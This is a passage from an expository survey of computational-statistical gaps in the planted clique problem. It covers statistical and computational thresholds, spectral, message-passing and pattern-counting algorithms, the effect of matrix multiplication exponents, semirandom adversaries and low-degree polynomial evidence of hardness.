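# Computational-Statistical Gaps in Inferring the Structure of Interacting Systems

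## How data can be sufficient while computation is not

A computational-statistical gap is a range of problem settings in which the data contain enough information to reveal a hidden structure, but no known algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. The structure might be a group of accounts acting together on a social network, or the pattern of influence among members of a parliament. An observer with unlimited computing time could test every possible group or pattern and keep the one that fits the data best. On a real computer, that search would take too long even for a modest population, and the known faster methods work only if the structure is larger, or the data cleaner, than exhaustive search requires. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys several dozen problems with such gaps, from finding communities in networks to picking out the few variables behind most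 of the variation in a large data set.

### Graphs with something hidden in them

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and links between some pairs of vertices, called edges. In a graph of friendships, the people are the vertices and each friendship is an edge. The simplest random graph is the Erdős–Rényi graph, G(n, p). It has n vertices, and an edge joins each pair with probability p, independently of the other pairs.

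Researchers study hidden structure by defining two models for generating data. The null model contains no structure; G(n, 1/2) is a common choice. The planted model starts in the same way and then inserts a structure at random. In the planted clique problem, the standard example in this field, the structure is a clique, a set of vertices that all have edges to one another. One picks k of the n vertices at random and adds every missing edge among them. The placement must be random because, as Wein points out, a trivial algorithm with the answer written into it would succeed if the clique were always on the same vertices. The observer knows everything about both models, including the value of k, except the outcome of the random choices.

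Detection means deciding which of the two models produced the data, and recovery means identifying the vertices that belong to the structure. A test achieves strong detection if the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss goes to zero as n grows. It achieves weak detection if that sum stays below 1 by some fixed amount, which is better than guessing.

A method that recovers a planted clique can also be used to detect one, by checking whether the k vertices it returns form a clique. But a method that detects a planted structure may not recover it. For example, a patch of vertices with somewhat more edges than usual raises the total number of edges in the graph, so counting edges can reveal that the patch exists but not where it is. Wein describes settings where the best known recovery methods need a much stronger signal than this count does. For cliques well below √n in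 size, however, Hirahara and Shimizu proved that fast detection and fast recovery are either both possible or both impossible. Shimizu explains this result informally in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*.

Theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n makes an n³ method eight times slower, which is tolerable. Trying every set of k vertices takes longer than polynomial time if k grows with n, because the number of such sets then outgrows every fixed power of n.

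This gives two thresholds. The statistical threshold is the signal strength below which no method succeeds, whatever its running time. The computational threshold is the signal strength below which nobody knows, or expects to find, a polynomial-time method that succeeds. For planted clique, the signal strength is k, and the thresholds lie near 2 log₂ n and √n. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case as three regions: impossible below the statistical threshold, hard between the two thresholds, and easy above the computational one.

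Of these labels, "hard" is always a conjecture. "Easy" can be proved by giving an algorithm with a proof of correctness, and "impossible" can often be proved with classical statistics. For planted clique, however, the impossibility proof covers only detection, and experts expect the same limit for recovery, according to Wein.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

Computer science has a famous theory of hard problems, which seems at first to apply here. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. Such a group is called a clique, and finding large cliques is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial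 time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

But that definition describes worst-case hardness, because it concerns methods that work on every input. Average-case hardness means that fast methods fail on typical inputs from a stated random process, and a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs.

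If we flip a fair coin for each possible friendship among 10,000 people, everyone ends up with about 5,000 friends, give or take 50 or so. If we then pick 1,000 people at random and make them all friends with each other, their friend counts rise to about 5,500. This is far outside the normal spread, so a program can find them by sorting everyone by number of friends. Someone choosing the friendships by hand could defeat the program by giving everybody the same number of friends. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness means that every fast method fails on some graphs. But it doesn't establish whether coin flips ever produce such graphs in practice, so we can't infer from it whether typical inputs are easy or hard.

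Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, show why "fast on typical inputs" should not be defined as having a polynomial average running time. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on all inputs of length n except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the bad one adds a single step to the average. On a different type of machine that squares every running time, the bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps and the average becomes exponential, so whether the algorithm counts as fast depends on the machine. The computer scientist Leonid Levin fixed the definition by requiring that long runs be correspondingly rare: the chance of needing more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by some fixed positive power of T. Work on planted structures mostly uses a simpler standard, which requires an algorithm to be fast on every input and correct with probability close to 1.

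### What the observer gets to see

In the planted clique problem, the observer has the complete list of links. Many observers have less information or a different type of data, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

- The links themselves, such as a record of who messages whom. The observer looks for a pattern in a graph that is in plain view.
- Snapshots of behaviour without links, such as the votes of every member of a parliament on many unrelated bills. The observer has to infer the interaction graph, in which an edge joins two units when one directly affects the behaviour of the other.
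- Behaviour over time or under intervention. The observer sees who changed first and who followed, or deliberately changes one unit and watches the rest.

Whether a gap exists, and how wide it is, differs among them. In a hypothetical system of 1,000 switches, all but one flip at random, and the last is on exactly when an odd number of ten particular switches are on, apart from an occasional error. In snapshots, the last switch looks unrelated to any nine of the ten together, and a correlation appears only in a test that includes all ten. A few hundred snapshots contain enough information to single out the right group. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten to try, and although cleverer methods shorten the search, all the known ones slow down steeply as the group gets larger. An observer who can intervene can avoid this search by flipping one switch at a time, holding everything else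 still, and noting whether the last one responds. That takes about a thousand flips, with some repetition to average out the errors.

According to Maleki and colleagues, most work on gaps assumes simple models with independent, uniform observations, and questions about time series and network-structured observations remain largely unexplored. Wein suggests that if even an idealised version of a problem is hard, the real one is presumably harder, and the sensible response is to collect more data. This seems right when the real problem only adds noise and complications, but it is much less safe when the real data also contain useful information that the model left out, such as time stamps.

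### Why nobody can prove that a gap is real

Searching for cliques is an NP problem, because checking whether k given vertices form a clique takes only k(k − 1)/2 look-ups. If P equaled NP, some polynomial-time method would find the largest clique in every graph. It would also find planted cliques down to the statistical threshold, so there would be no gap. A proof that the planted clique gap is real would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. Wein makes the same point about this whole family of problems.

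P versus NP is still open. Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026, believes that the two classes differ but sees no good approach to a proof, because a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including ones that nobody has imagined. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue that theorists have regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. That result limits only circuits restricted to addition and multiplication, not computation in general.

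Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle whether planted clique is hard, because it would concern worst-case inputs and planted clique concerns typical ones. Whether worst-case hardness implies hardness on typical inputs is a major open question. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that one natural way to prove this, a reduction that fixes all its queries to the average-case solver in advance, cannot work unless the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses (*A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, 2013). Most theorists think the hierarchy does not collapse. Levin built a theory of average-case hardness with its own hardest problem, but that problem is an artificial one about simulating abstract machines. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) states that the classical theory does not help with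 planted inputs.

Another reason to expect no easy proof that planted clique is hard is that it would also prove that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptography depends on them. Shimizu constructs one that takes a random graph and a random set of k vertices, and outputs the graph with a clique added on that set. Computing the output is trivial, but reversing the function means finding the clique. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, go further and base a public-key encryption scheme on a somewhat strengthened planted clique conjecture and a second assumption, about noisy linear equations.

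### What researchers use in place of proof

Without a proof, the case for any particular gap rests on several kinds of evidence.

- The best known algorithms prove that a setting is easy; where they all fail, a better one may simply be waiting for someone to invent it.
- Lower bounds for a restricted class of algorithms, such as tests built from low-degree polynomials in the data, prove that everything in the class fails, and leave open whether something outside it succeeds.
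- Counterexamples, in which a fast algorithm solves a problem that such bounds had marked as hard, expose a weak spot in the method of prediction but not how far the weakness extends.
- Calculations borrowed from statistical physics predict both thresholds with great precision, largely without rigorous proof, as *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps* (2018) acknowledges.
- A reduction from planted clique to another problem proves that the other problem is hard if planted clique is; it cannot supply the "if".
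- Experiments on simulated and real networks measure how existing programs perform at realistic sizes, and cannot exclude a better program.
- Field observation records what investigators have managed to uncover in real populations, and seldom what they missed.

Maleki and colleagues note that different frameworks sometimes give different predictions for the same problem, so their agreement is some evidence that a prediction is right. But the frameworks are not independent, which weakens this evidence. Wein describes a problem about equations modulo 2 for which nearly all of the restricted-class methods, and the physics approach, give wrong predictions.

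### Thresholds at realistic sizes

All of these thresholds describe the limit as n tends to infinity. For a network of fixed size they are rough guides, and the constants that the theory ignores can matter a good deal. With a million vertices, √n is 1,000 and 2 log₂ n is about 40, but the gap narrows to 100 against about 27 with 10,000 vertices.

Even the figure of 27 is too high. The expected number of k-vertex cliques that arise by chance in G(n, 1/2) is the number of sets of k vertices times 2 to the power −k(k − 1)/2. Merrill and Tsilivis use this quantity in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps* to derive an upper bound on the largest chance clique. For 10,000 vertices, about a dozen cliques of size 21 are expected, and there is almost certainly none of size 22. Kunisky and Mao (2026) show in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering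 planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that a longer but still polynomial running time makes it possible to find cliques that are a smaller fraction of √n. In a network of this size, such improvements in the constant factor could close much of the gap between the two thresholds.

A polynomial-time algorithm can also be impractical. Sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family that theorists often treat as a stand-in for all efficient algorithms, run in polynomial time at each fixed setting of a parameter called the degree. But Maleki and colleagues quote a researcher's estimate that degree 6 with only 100 variables would need about a petabyte of memory. That researcher's own team had struggled to run degree 4 with 16 variables on a computing cluster.

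## Planted clique: how far the best algorithms reach

In the 1990s, Jerrum and Kučera independently posed the problem of finding a clique planted on k random vertices of G(n, 1/2). Polynomial-time algorithms can find the clique when k is any fixed fraction of √n, but they take longer for smaller fractions. No known polynomial-time algorithm works when k/√n tends to zero as n grows.

### Where 2 log₂ n comes from

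The statistical threshold follows from the expected number of chance cliques of size k. If C(n, k) stands for the number of sets of k vertices, this is

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k − 1)/2).

When k is much smaller than n, C(n, k) is close to nᵏ/k!. If we ignore the k!, the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of k-cliques is about k(log₂ n − k/2), which is positive when k is below 2 log₂ n and negative above it. Since the expected number is 2 raised to this power, and the factor of k magnifies changes in the bracket, it falls from enormous to tiny within a narrow range of k.

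Exhaustive search finds a planted clique above the threshold, because it is almost certainly the only clique of its size. Below the threshold, the graph contains so many chance cliques of size k that the planted one can't be distinguished from them. The k! lowers the crossing point by roughly 2 log₂ log₂ n. This correction becomes negligible relative to 2 log₂ n as n grows, but it explains why the largest chance cliques among 10,000 vertices have size 21 rather than 27, the value of 2 log₂ n.

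Exhaustive search only needs to try sets of vertices smaller than the clique. Dekel, Gurel-Gurevich and Peres (2010), in *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability*, proved that log₂ n + 1 members are enough to reveal the rest, unless the clique is barely above the statistical threshold. A vertex outside the clique has edges to all s known members with probability 2⁻ˢ, so when s is log₂ n + 1, the expected number of such vertices is only about 1/2. An exhaustive search can therefore go through every set of log₂ n + 1 vertices, collect the common neighbours of each set, and look for the clique among them.

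The number of such sets is n^O(log n), which grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any fixed power of n. With 10,000 vertices there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ sets of 15. A program that drops a set at the first missing edge would still have to examine about 2 × 10²⁰ smaller cliques.

### Counting neighbours

The simplest fast method, which Kučera noticed in 1995, is to take the k vertices with the most edges. This is the sorting method that found 1,000 friends among 10,000 people. Membership in the clique adds about k/2 edges to a vertex, and the number of edges at a vertex ordinarily varies by about √n/2, so one might expect the method to work once k is a few times √n.

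Identifying the clique by vertex degree requires k to be somewhat larger than order √n, because the method has to classify every vertex correctly. Suppose the clique has 500 members among 10,000 vertices. Each member gains about 250 edges, which is five times the standard deviation of 50. But the highest-degree outsiders among the 9,500 are nearly four standard deviations above average, and the lowest-degree members are only about two above, so the two groups overlap. In general, the largest chance excess is of order √(n log n), so k has to be of that order too. Dekel and colleagues bound the probability of failure by 2(n + k)e^(−k²/8n). For 1,000 members among 10,000 vertices, this is about 8%.

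An algorithm can find cliques this large without reading the whole graph. Mardia, Asi and Chandrasekher (2020), in *Finding Planted Cliques in Sublinear Time*, recover them in about n^(3/2) steps, although the graph has about n²/2 pairs of vertices.

### Eigenvectors and seed sets

A spectral method combines evidence from all the vertices, whereas counting edges judges each vertex separately. The method represents the graph as a matrix, with +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge. The planted clique contributes a block of +1s whose only non-zero eigenvalue is k, and the random signs elsewhere contribute eigenvalues of order √n. If k is a large enough multiple of √n, the block dominates and the largest entries of the leading eigenvector are mostly on clique vertices.

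Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov published the first algorithm of this type in 1998. They used the second eigenvector of the ordinary 0/1 adjacency matrix because the first mainly reflects the overall density of edges. The algorithm takes the k vertices with the largest entries, which include at least half of the clique, and uses their edges to identify the remaining members. The proof covers cliques of at least 10√n vertices, and the algorithm runs in O(n³) time.

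A better analysis lowers the constant from 10 to 1, but no further. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Finding Hidden Cliques of Size √(N/e) in Nearly Linear Time*, showed that the leading eigenvector correlates with the clique when k is a fixed percentage above √n. When k is a fixed percentage below √n, the first few eigenvectors are hardly closer to the clique than a random direction. They attribute this limit to the fact that the method does not use the clique's very small size relative to the graph. Kunisky and Mao mention a modified spectral test that might detect cliques down to 0.76√n, but that figure is still a conjecture.

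Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also showed how to find smaller cliques by using more time, a technique known as boosting. The algorithm picks a seed set of s vertices and keeps only the vertices adjacent to all of them. If all the seeds lie in the clique, every other clique member is kept, while a vertex outside the clique is kept with probability 2⁻ˢ. This leaves a planted clique problem with about n/2ˢ vertices and a clique of almost the original size. The ratio of k to the square root of the number of vertices rises by a factor of 2^(s/2), so two seeds double it.

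The program doesn't know which vertices are in the clique, so it has to try many seed sets. Trying all sets of s vertices multiplies the running time by about n^s. Kunisky and Mao point out that trying random sets instead reduces this factor to about n^(s/2), because a random set of s vertices falls inside a clique of order √n with probability about n^(−s/2). Halving the clique size then multiplies the running time by about n.

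Boosting therefore finds cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n in polynomial time, but it stops helping when cliques are as small as n^0.4 vertices. At that size, the seeds have to make up a factor of n^0.1, which takes at least 0.2 log₂ n of them. That number grows with n, so the running time is back to n^O(log n).

### Faster algorithms for cliques below √n

Dekel and colleagues find the clique without using eigenvectors. Their algorithm repeatedly sets aside a random sample of the vertices and keeps only those outside the sample that have unusually many neighbours in it. Each round removes some clique members but a larger share of the other vertices. With their settings and a clique of size 1.65√n, a round keeps about 14.8% of the vertices and 38.5% of the clique. Because the square root of 0.148 is almost exactly 0.385, the ratio of clique size to the square root of the number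 of remaining vertices barely rises, so the basic version needs cliques larger than 1.65√n. A refinement lowers the constant to 1.261. Both versions run in O(n²) time, which is linear in the input size because the input lists all pairs of vertices.

Deshpande and Montanari were the first to get provably below √n in nearly linear time. They started from belief propagation, a method for approximating the probability of each unknown given the data. For every ordered pair of vertices i and j, their algorithm stores a number θ(i→j), which measures the evidence that i belongs to the clique, leaving out anything that came from j. In each round it replaces these numbers by

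θ(i→j) = (1/√n) × Σ W(ℓ, i) f(θ(ℓ→i)),

where the sum runs over all vertices ℓ except i and j, and W is the matrix of +1s and −1s. The exclusion of j keeps evidence from bouncing straight back to the vertex it came from. If f simply returned its input, the rounds would amount to the standard way of computing a leading eigenvector. A suitable nonlinear f gives more weight to the few vertices with strong evidence, and so makes use of the fact that the clique is small.

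The algorithm takes O(n² log n) time and finds cliques larger than √(n/e), or about 0.61√n. Below that size the numbers settle on values that carry no information about the clique. Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) might be a limit for every nearly linear algorithm. As evidence, they proved that in a related problem on sparse, tree-like graphs, no algorithm that looks only at a fixed neighbourhood of each vertex can beat a corresponding threshold. Substituting the degree of a complete graph into that threshold gives √(n/e), although the theorem doesn't cover complete graphs.

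### Counting patterns with signs

Kunisky and Mao found in September 2026 that the e in this formula comes from counting trees. Their test uses a family of small patterns, such as a path on three vertices. For each placement of a pattern in the graph, the test multiplies the +1s and −1s on the pairs of vertices that the pattern joins. This product is always +1 inside the clique, but is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in a purely random graph. The test adds up the products over all placements of all patterns in the family and reports a clique if the total is large.

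Suppose the family has M patterns, each on v labelled vertices. A planted clique raises the expected total from 0 to about M × kᵛ. In a purely random graph the variance of the total is about M × nᵛ × v!. If we write k as λ√n, then the square of the signal divided by the variance of the noise is

(M/v!) × λ^(2v).

If M/v! grows like cᵛ, this ratio grows without limit whenever λ > 1/√c. The fluctuations in the planted model must also stay small, which Kunisky and Mao ensure by using only connected patterns.

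Finding smaller cliques therefore depends on how many patterns a program can feasibly count. There are v^(v − 2) labelled trees on v vertices, which gives c = e and the 0.61√n threshold of Deshpande and Montanari. Theorists had already understood informally that message passing amounts to counting signed trees. The next larger family is the connected graphs with treewidth at most 2, where treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Each such graph can be built by starting with an edge, repeatedly adding a new vertex joined to both ends of an existing edge, and then deleting some edges. For these graphs c is about 9.07, which lowers the smallest detectable clique to 0.332√n.

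Much richer families of counts would contain enough information to detect cliques far smaller than √n, but they take too long to compute. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cliques that small.

Even for simple patterns, checking the placements one by one would take about nᵛ steps. Kunisky and Mao avoid this with colour-coding. They give each vertex one of v colours at random and count only the placements that use every colour once. The program can then assemble a pattern piece by piece, storing which colours it has used and where the next piece attaches, but not every vertex. It averages the results over many colourings. For patterns of treewidth at most t, the total time is about n^(t + 1), or n³ for treewidth 2.

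Fast matrix multiplication reduces the running time further. For treewidth 2, the intermediate results are matrices with a row and a column for every vertex, and joining two pieces at a shared vertex means multiplying their matrices. This reduces the n³ to n^ω, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent, the smallest number such that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in O(n^(ω+ε)) operations for every ε > 0.

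Kunisky and Mao's second algorithm combines tree counts with seed sets. It processes all the seed sets together in rectangular matrix products, with one row for each set. It reaches 0.429√n with one seed and 0.303√n with two.

### What the exact value of ω changes

The schoolbook method for multiplying matrices takes about n³ operations. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, later work brought it to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. If it is 2, Kunisky and Mao's treewidth-2 algorithm would find cliques of size 0.332√n in nearly linear time, and the answer to Deshpande and Montanari's question would be no.

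On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). OpenAI also formalised this value in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The upper bound had come in October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turned it into an explicit recursive algorithm. The November paper added the lower bound, under which any arithmetic circuit for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions.

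The upper bound cuts the time for cliques of size 0.332√n from about n^2.37 to n^2.25. OpenAI's lower bound means that faster matrix multiplication cannot reduce it further. The lower bound also rules out ω = 2, which Kunisky and Mao's claim of nearly linear time required. A nearly linear algorithm for cliques of this size could still exist, because the lower bound applies to multiplying arbitrary matrices, and another algorithm might not need to do that.

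The answer to Deshpande and Montanari's question is still no, however, because the rectangular products let nearly linear algorithms get below √(n/e). Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, extended OpenAI's upper bound to matrices of unequal dimensions. When two of the three dimensions are n and the third is √n, the exponent is exactly 2. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved the same over every field. The tree count with one seed uses products of this shape. Putting the new exponent into Kunisky and Mao's theorem gives a running time of n^(2 + o(1)) for cliques of size 0.429√n, with no unproved assumption.

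The table gives the exponent of n in the running time of randomised algorithms. The second and third columns are from Kunisky and Mao, and the last comes from inserting the new matrix multiplication bounds into their formulas.

| Clique size | Earlier methods | Kunisky and Mao | With the new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607√n | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.429√n | 2.5 | 2.04 | 2 |
| 0.332√n | 3 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
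| 0.303√n | 3 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| 0.215√n | 3.5 | 2.79 | 2.67 |
| 0.152√n | 4 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| 0.107√n | 4.5 | 3.72 | 3.60 |
| 0.076√n | 5 | 4.20 | 4.08 |

With random seeds, the tree count reaches cliques of size 0.303√n with the same running-time exponent that the treewidth-2 count needs for size 0.332√n. The treewidth-2 count has an advantage when the algorithm must be deterministic and work wherever the clique lies, because it can still detect a clique in n^ω time.

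None of this narrows the main gap, because the clique size in every row is a fixed multiple of √n, and the exponent grows as the multiple shrinks. Semidefinite programming, gradient descent and a modified random search also reach only constant multiples of √n. Frieze and Kannan showed that maximising a certain cubic expression would reveal cliques only a little larger than the cube root of n, but nobody knows how to maximise it in polynomial time. Lower bounds for several restricted classes of algorithm also suggest a limit of order √n.

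### The gap at three sizes

The second column of the next table gives the largest size at which the expected number of chance cliques is at least one. The other columns give the asymptotic formulas.

| Vertices | Largest chance clique | 2 log₂ n | 0.332√n | 0.61√n | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 | 27 | 33 | 61 | 100 |
| 1 million | 33 | 40 | 332 | 607 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 52 | 60 | 10,500 | 19,200 | 31,600 |

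With 10,000 vertices, 2 log₂ n and 0.332√n differ by only six vertices. The second is about 8 times the first at a million vertices and about 175 times at a billion. In a graph of a billion vertices, a clique of 1,000 could be found with unlimited computing time, but it is about ten times too small for the 0.332√n algorithm. The last row of the table of exponents lowers the clique size to about 2,400, but the running time of n^4.08 is then more than 10³⁶ operations. Even reading the graph once requires checking 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of vertices.

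The narrow gap at 10,000 vertices is also somewhat suspect. Taken literally, the row for 0.215√n means that a planted clique of 21 vertices can be recovered, but about a dozen cliques of that size are expected by chance. No algorithm can tell the planted clique from the others, so the asymptotic formulas must already be inaccurate at this size.

The details of the treewidth-2 algorithm suggest that, on a graph of 10,000 vertices, it fails well before the clique shrinks to the supposed limit. Kunisky and Mao use patterns with √(log n) vertices, rounded down, which is 3 when n is 10,000. Only four connected patterns exist on three labelled vertices: three paths and a triangle. For a planted clique of 34, just above the supposed limit, their formulas give a shift in the total of only about 1/34 of the noise's standard deviation, so the test would be useless. Larger patterns would strengthen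 the signal, but the number of patterns and colourings rises steeply with their size, and the theory can ignore this growth only because n goes to infinity.

The new matrix multiplication algorithms have a similar limitation. Maier notes that the result is about asymptotic operation counts and would not change practical computing. For real networks of around 10,000 vertices, 0.332√n is better read as a sign that theory leaves room for improvement than as the size of clique a program could find today.

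### When the rest of the graph is not random

All of these algorithms rely on the edges outside the clique being random, and an adversary who controls some of them can exploit this. Giving a vertex outside the clique k extra edges is enough to place it wrongly among the vertices with the most neighbours. Feige and Kilian introduced semirandom models to study this kind of interference. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) studies a version in which the edges between the clique and the other vertices are still random, but an adversary sees them and then chooses all the edges among the other vertices.

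The adversary can build up to (n − k)/k other cliques of size k from the vertices outside the planted clique. No algorithm can then identify the original, so the task becomes producing a list of about n/k candidates that includes it. Steinhardt proved that even this is impossible when k is far below √n, regardless of computing time. The statistical threshold therefore rises from 2 log₂ n to about √n.

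Fast algorithms now come close to the new threshold. The basic idea is to take inner products between columns of the matrix of +1s and −1s. Two clique members agree on all k rows that belong to the clique and match at random elsewhere, so their inner product is around k. For a member and an outsider, the random edges make it around zero. Both values vary by about √n. The algorithm picks a vertex at random, collects every vertex whose inner product with it is at least k/2, and repeats until it is likely to have started from a member at least once.

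The adversary can spoil some of these comparisons by adjusting an outsider's edges to the other outsiders. The available proof for single starting vertices therefore needs a clique larger than about n^(3/4). Błasiok, Buhai, Kothari and Steurer made interference harder by starting from three vertices and multiplying their columns. If all three are members, the product is +1 on every row of the clique and a random sign elsewhere, so it works like a single member's column. But there are many more triples than single vertices, and the adversary cannot spoil enough of them at once. Their proof works for cliques as small as about √n (log n)². Guruswami and Wang kept the algorithm and tightened the analysis, lowering the bound to √(n log n), with a 99% chance that the list includes the right clique.

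In this model, what is possible in principle and what a polynomial-time algorithm can do now differ by a factor of only about √(log n). The gap is this small because the adversary makes small cliques impossible to identify, not because it makes them easier to find. The algorithm also needs on the order of (n/k)³ random triples, or tens of millions for a clique near the limit in a graph of a million vertices. It also assumes that the edges between the clique and the other vertices are random, and a group could break this assumption by choosing its outside contacts carefully.

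## Low-degree polynomials: ruling out a large class of tests

Counting neighbours, computing eigenvectors, passing messages and counting signed trees are all ways to find a planted clique by multiplying and adding entries of the matrix of +1s and −1s. Each one therefore evaluates a polynomial in the data, at least approximately. If no polynomial of modest degree distinguishes the planted model from the null model, all four methods fail, and so do many other algorithms, including some not yet invented. Theorists can often prove such a statement in a page or two, and they use it widely as evidence for computational-statistical gaps.

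The low-degree method grew out of a much harder proof about sum-of-squares algorithms, which put an upper limit on the size of the largest clique in a graph. Higher degrees give better limits but take more time. The largest clique in G(n, 1/2) has only about 2 log₂ n vertices, but *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) proved that the limit from a degree-d algorithm is at least n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) for some constant c. The limit therefore remains close to √n while d is much smaller than log n. The proof constructs statistics of a fictitious clique that have to match the planted model on low-degree polynomials. Hopkins and others then proposed using the polynomials alone as evidence of hardness, which takes far less work.

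### Fast tests as polynomials

Let W again be the matrix of +1s and −1s. The degree of a polynomial in these signs is the largest number of signs multiplied together in any one term. The total number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3.

A polynomial can substitute for the leading eigenvalue, which is not itself a polynomial. With a clique of 200 planted among 10,000 vertices, the leading eigenvalue of W is about 250, and the others are at most about 200 in absolute value. The 42nd power of the leading eigenvalue is therefore at least about 1.25⁴² ≈ 11,750 times that of any other, so it exceeds the other 9,999 powers combined. The sum of all these powers equals the sum of the diagonal entries of W⁴², which is a polynomial of degree 42 in the signs. For larger graphs the power has to grow in proportion to log n, because there are more eigenvalues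 to outweigh. This is why theorists usually count degrees up to log n, or somewhat above it, as low.

A low-degree polynomial can still be slow to evaluate. A polynomial of degree 42 in 50 million signs can have far more terms than any computer could list, and W⁴² is practical to compute only because it takes just seven matrix multiplications. Most polynomials of that degree have no known shortcut. A proof that all polynomials of that degree fail therefore rules out many slow tests as well as fast ones. But some fast algorithms, such as the standard method for solving linear equations, do things that no low-degree polynomial can reproduce.

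### The low-degree advantage

Write E₀ and Var₀ for the mean and variance under the null model, and E₁ for the mean under the planted model. The low-degree advantage is

Adv(D) = max (E₁[f] − E₀[f]) / √Var₀[f],

where the maximum runs over all polynomials f of degree at most D that vary under the null model. It measures how far planting the structure can shift a polynomial, in units of the polynomial's ordinary fluctuations.

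A polynomial strongly separates the two models if the difference between its means under them becomes arbitrarily large compared with its standard deviation under either one. A test that places a threshold halfway between the means then rarely makes either kind of error. If Adv(D) stays bounded as n grows, no polynomial of degree D strongly separates the models, because the difference in means stays bounded relative to the standard deviation under the null model. If Adv(D) tends to zero, the difference becomes negligible relative to that standard deviation.

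A large advantage does not guarantee a good test, because the definition does not account for fluctuations under the planted model. Suppose a planted model inserts nothing 99% of the time and connects every pair of vertices the other 1%. The average number of edges rises greatly, so the advantage is very large, but no test can detect a structure that is usually absent.

To compute the advantage, let W(α) be the product of the signs on a nonempty set α of vertex pairs. Under the null model, W(α) is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Products for different sets are uncorrelated, because multiplying two of them cancels the signs they share and leaves another product with mean 0. Since W(i, j)² = 1 removes any repeated factor, every polynomial of degree at most D is a weighted sum of these products plus a constant.

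If the weights are c(α), the difference in means is the sum of c(α) × E₁[W(α)], and the null variance is the sum of c(α)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best choice is to set each weight equal to E₁[W(α)]. This gives

Adv(D)² = Σ E₁[W(α)]²,

where the sum runs over all sets of between 1 and D pairs. The search for the best polynomial among infinitely many thus comes down to adding up the squares of some averages. With no limit on the degree, the best polynomial is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed graph under the planted model divided by its probability under the null model.

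### Signed triangles among 10,000 vertices

A signed triangle count multiplies the three signs in every set of three vertices and adds up the products. A graph with 10,000 vertices has about 1.67 × 10¹¹ such sets. Their products are uncorrelated under the null model, so the total has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 408,000.

With a planted clique of k vertices, the expected total is the number of triangles inside the clique, k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6. This is 19,600 for k = 50, 161,700 for k = 100 and about 1.3 million for k = 200. The table shows these shifts divided by the null standard deviation, alongside the corresponding values for the signed edge count (the sum of all the signs) and the maximum advantage among polynomials of degree at most 3.

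| Clique size | Signed edges | Signed triangles | Advantage at degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 23 |

The triangle count fluctuates by almost the same amount under the planted model as under the null, because only the few triangles inside the clique are fixed. With a threshold halfway between the two means, the false-alarm and miss rates are each about 5% for a clique of 200 vertices, about 42% for 100, and about 49% for 50, which is hardly better than guessing. The last column overstates how good a test could be for k = 200, since the best polynomial fluctuates more when a clique is present.

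The triangle ratio is close to (k/√n)³/√6, so halving the clique size k divides it by eight. The edge ratio is close to (k/√n)²/√2, so the same change divides it by only four. When k is below √n, a larger pattern gives a weaker signal, but there are many more kinds of larger patterns to add up. Whether low-degree polynomials can find a small clique depends on whether the number of patterns makes up for the weaker signal from each.

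### The planted clique calculation

Suppose the pairs in α touch v different vertices. If all v vertices are in the clique, every sign is +1 and so is their product. If any of them is outside, at least one sign is still a fair coin flip and the product has mean 0. The planted mean is therefore the probability that all v vertices are in the clique,

E₁[W(α)] = k(k − 1)…(k − v + 1) / (n(n − 1)…(n − v + 1)),

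which is at most (k/n)ᵛ. It depends on how many vertices the pattern touches, but not on how many edges it has.

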